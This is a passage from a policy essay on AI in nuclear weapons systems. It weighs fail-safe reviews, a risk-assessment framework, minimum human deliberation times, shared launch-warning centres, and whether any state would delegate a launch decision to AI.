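Independent reviewers can look for faults without proving how often a system fails. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 Nuclear Threat Initiative article by Isabelle Williams, calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are periodic examinations of how accidents, misjudgements or unauthorised people could lead to nuclear use. Williams warns that earlier reviews relied on two assumptions that may not hold for AI: that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

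The Pentagon investigation that exposed the Navy's vulnerable radio transmitter is a good argument for such reviews, because a test with 30 million simulated missile warnings would never have revealed that weakness. But a review that finds no weaknesses is hard to interpret, and governments keep the results secret, so reviews do little to reassure a rival.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes more specific checks for the United States. Testers would measure how often a model generates false content, attack it with known methods, and watch operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The memo recommends stricter oversight for early warning and decision support than for uses such as modelling how warheads age. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so officials could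 carry out every check and still approve a dangerous system.

### Minimum times and shared warnings

Another possible rule would guarantee people time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal includes waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences, which makes sense for interceptors.

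A five-second minimum for deliberation would be pointless for a nuclear launch, and a minimum long enough to be useful would change nuclear strategy. In Blair's timeline, a president who is briefed ten minutes after a Russian launch has about ten more to decide. A law requiring 15 minutes of deliberation would leave almost no chance of launching the silo missiles before impact, which would in effect abolish launch on warning, whether or not AI was involved. People who favour riding out an attack might welcome this, but they would have to win the argument for it openly, because a president's advisers would notice the effect at once.

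States can also make each other's launches easier to interpret. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a binding agreement to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty applies whether a radar operator or an AI makes the detection. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging launch data, but it never opened.

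In the invented case, a shared centre could help more than another improvement in the AI. An officer who sees a 90% report could ask the presumed attacker's officers what they see. Their denial would prove little, since an attacker would also deny it. Matching data on a research rocket or a falling satellite, or an advance notice that someone could check in seconds, would be much harder to dismiss. The notice would also have to reach the people or software assessing the warning, which Norway's did not in 1995.

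### Would any state delegate the launch?

Some analysts think a ban addresses a danger that doesn't exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Elected leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the decision, and would face a public outcry if they did. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. The military need is also small, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

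This argument is persuasive about a leader who is alive and able to give orders, but weaker about what should happen after that leader's death. Delegating the launch only for that case would leave a living leader in control of the decision, and it could make an enemy less confident of winning by striking the capital. Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter for roughly this reason, though they seem to have rejected it, which supports the AI Frontiers view of how leaders behave.

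A better reply is that AI can influence the launch decision even if no leader ever delegates it. According to a Nuclear Threat Initiative article, AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, where it can affect how leaders interpret a warning. Like Lin, Williams questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI's assessments.

AI Frontiers largely agrees about this danger. Its article warns of misperception and of manoeuvring missiles that could cut the time for a decision to under ten minutes. It favours limits on those missiles over "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. A promise that covers only the launch order may well be symbolic if no leader would hand that order to a machine anyway. Rules for warning software would be more than symbolic, because the US military already uses simpler forms of AI in its early-warning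 sensors.
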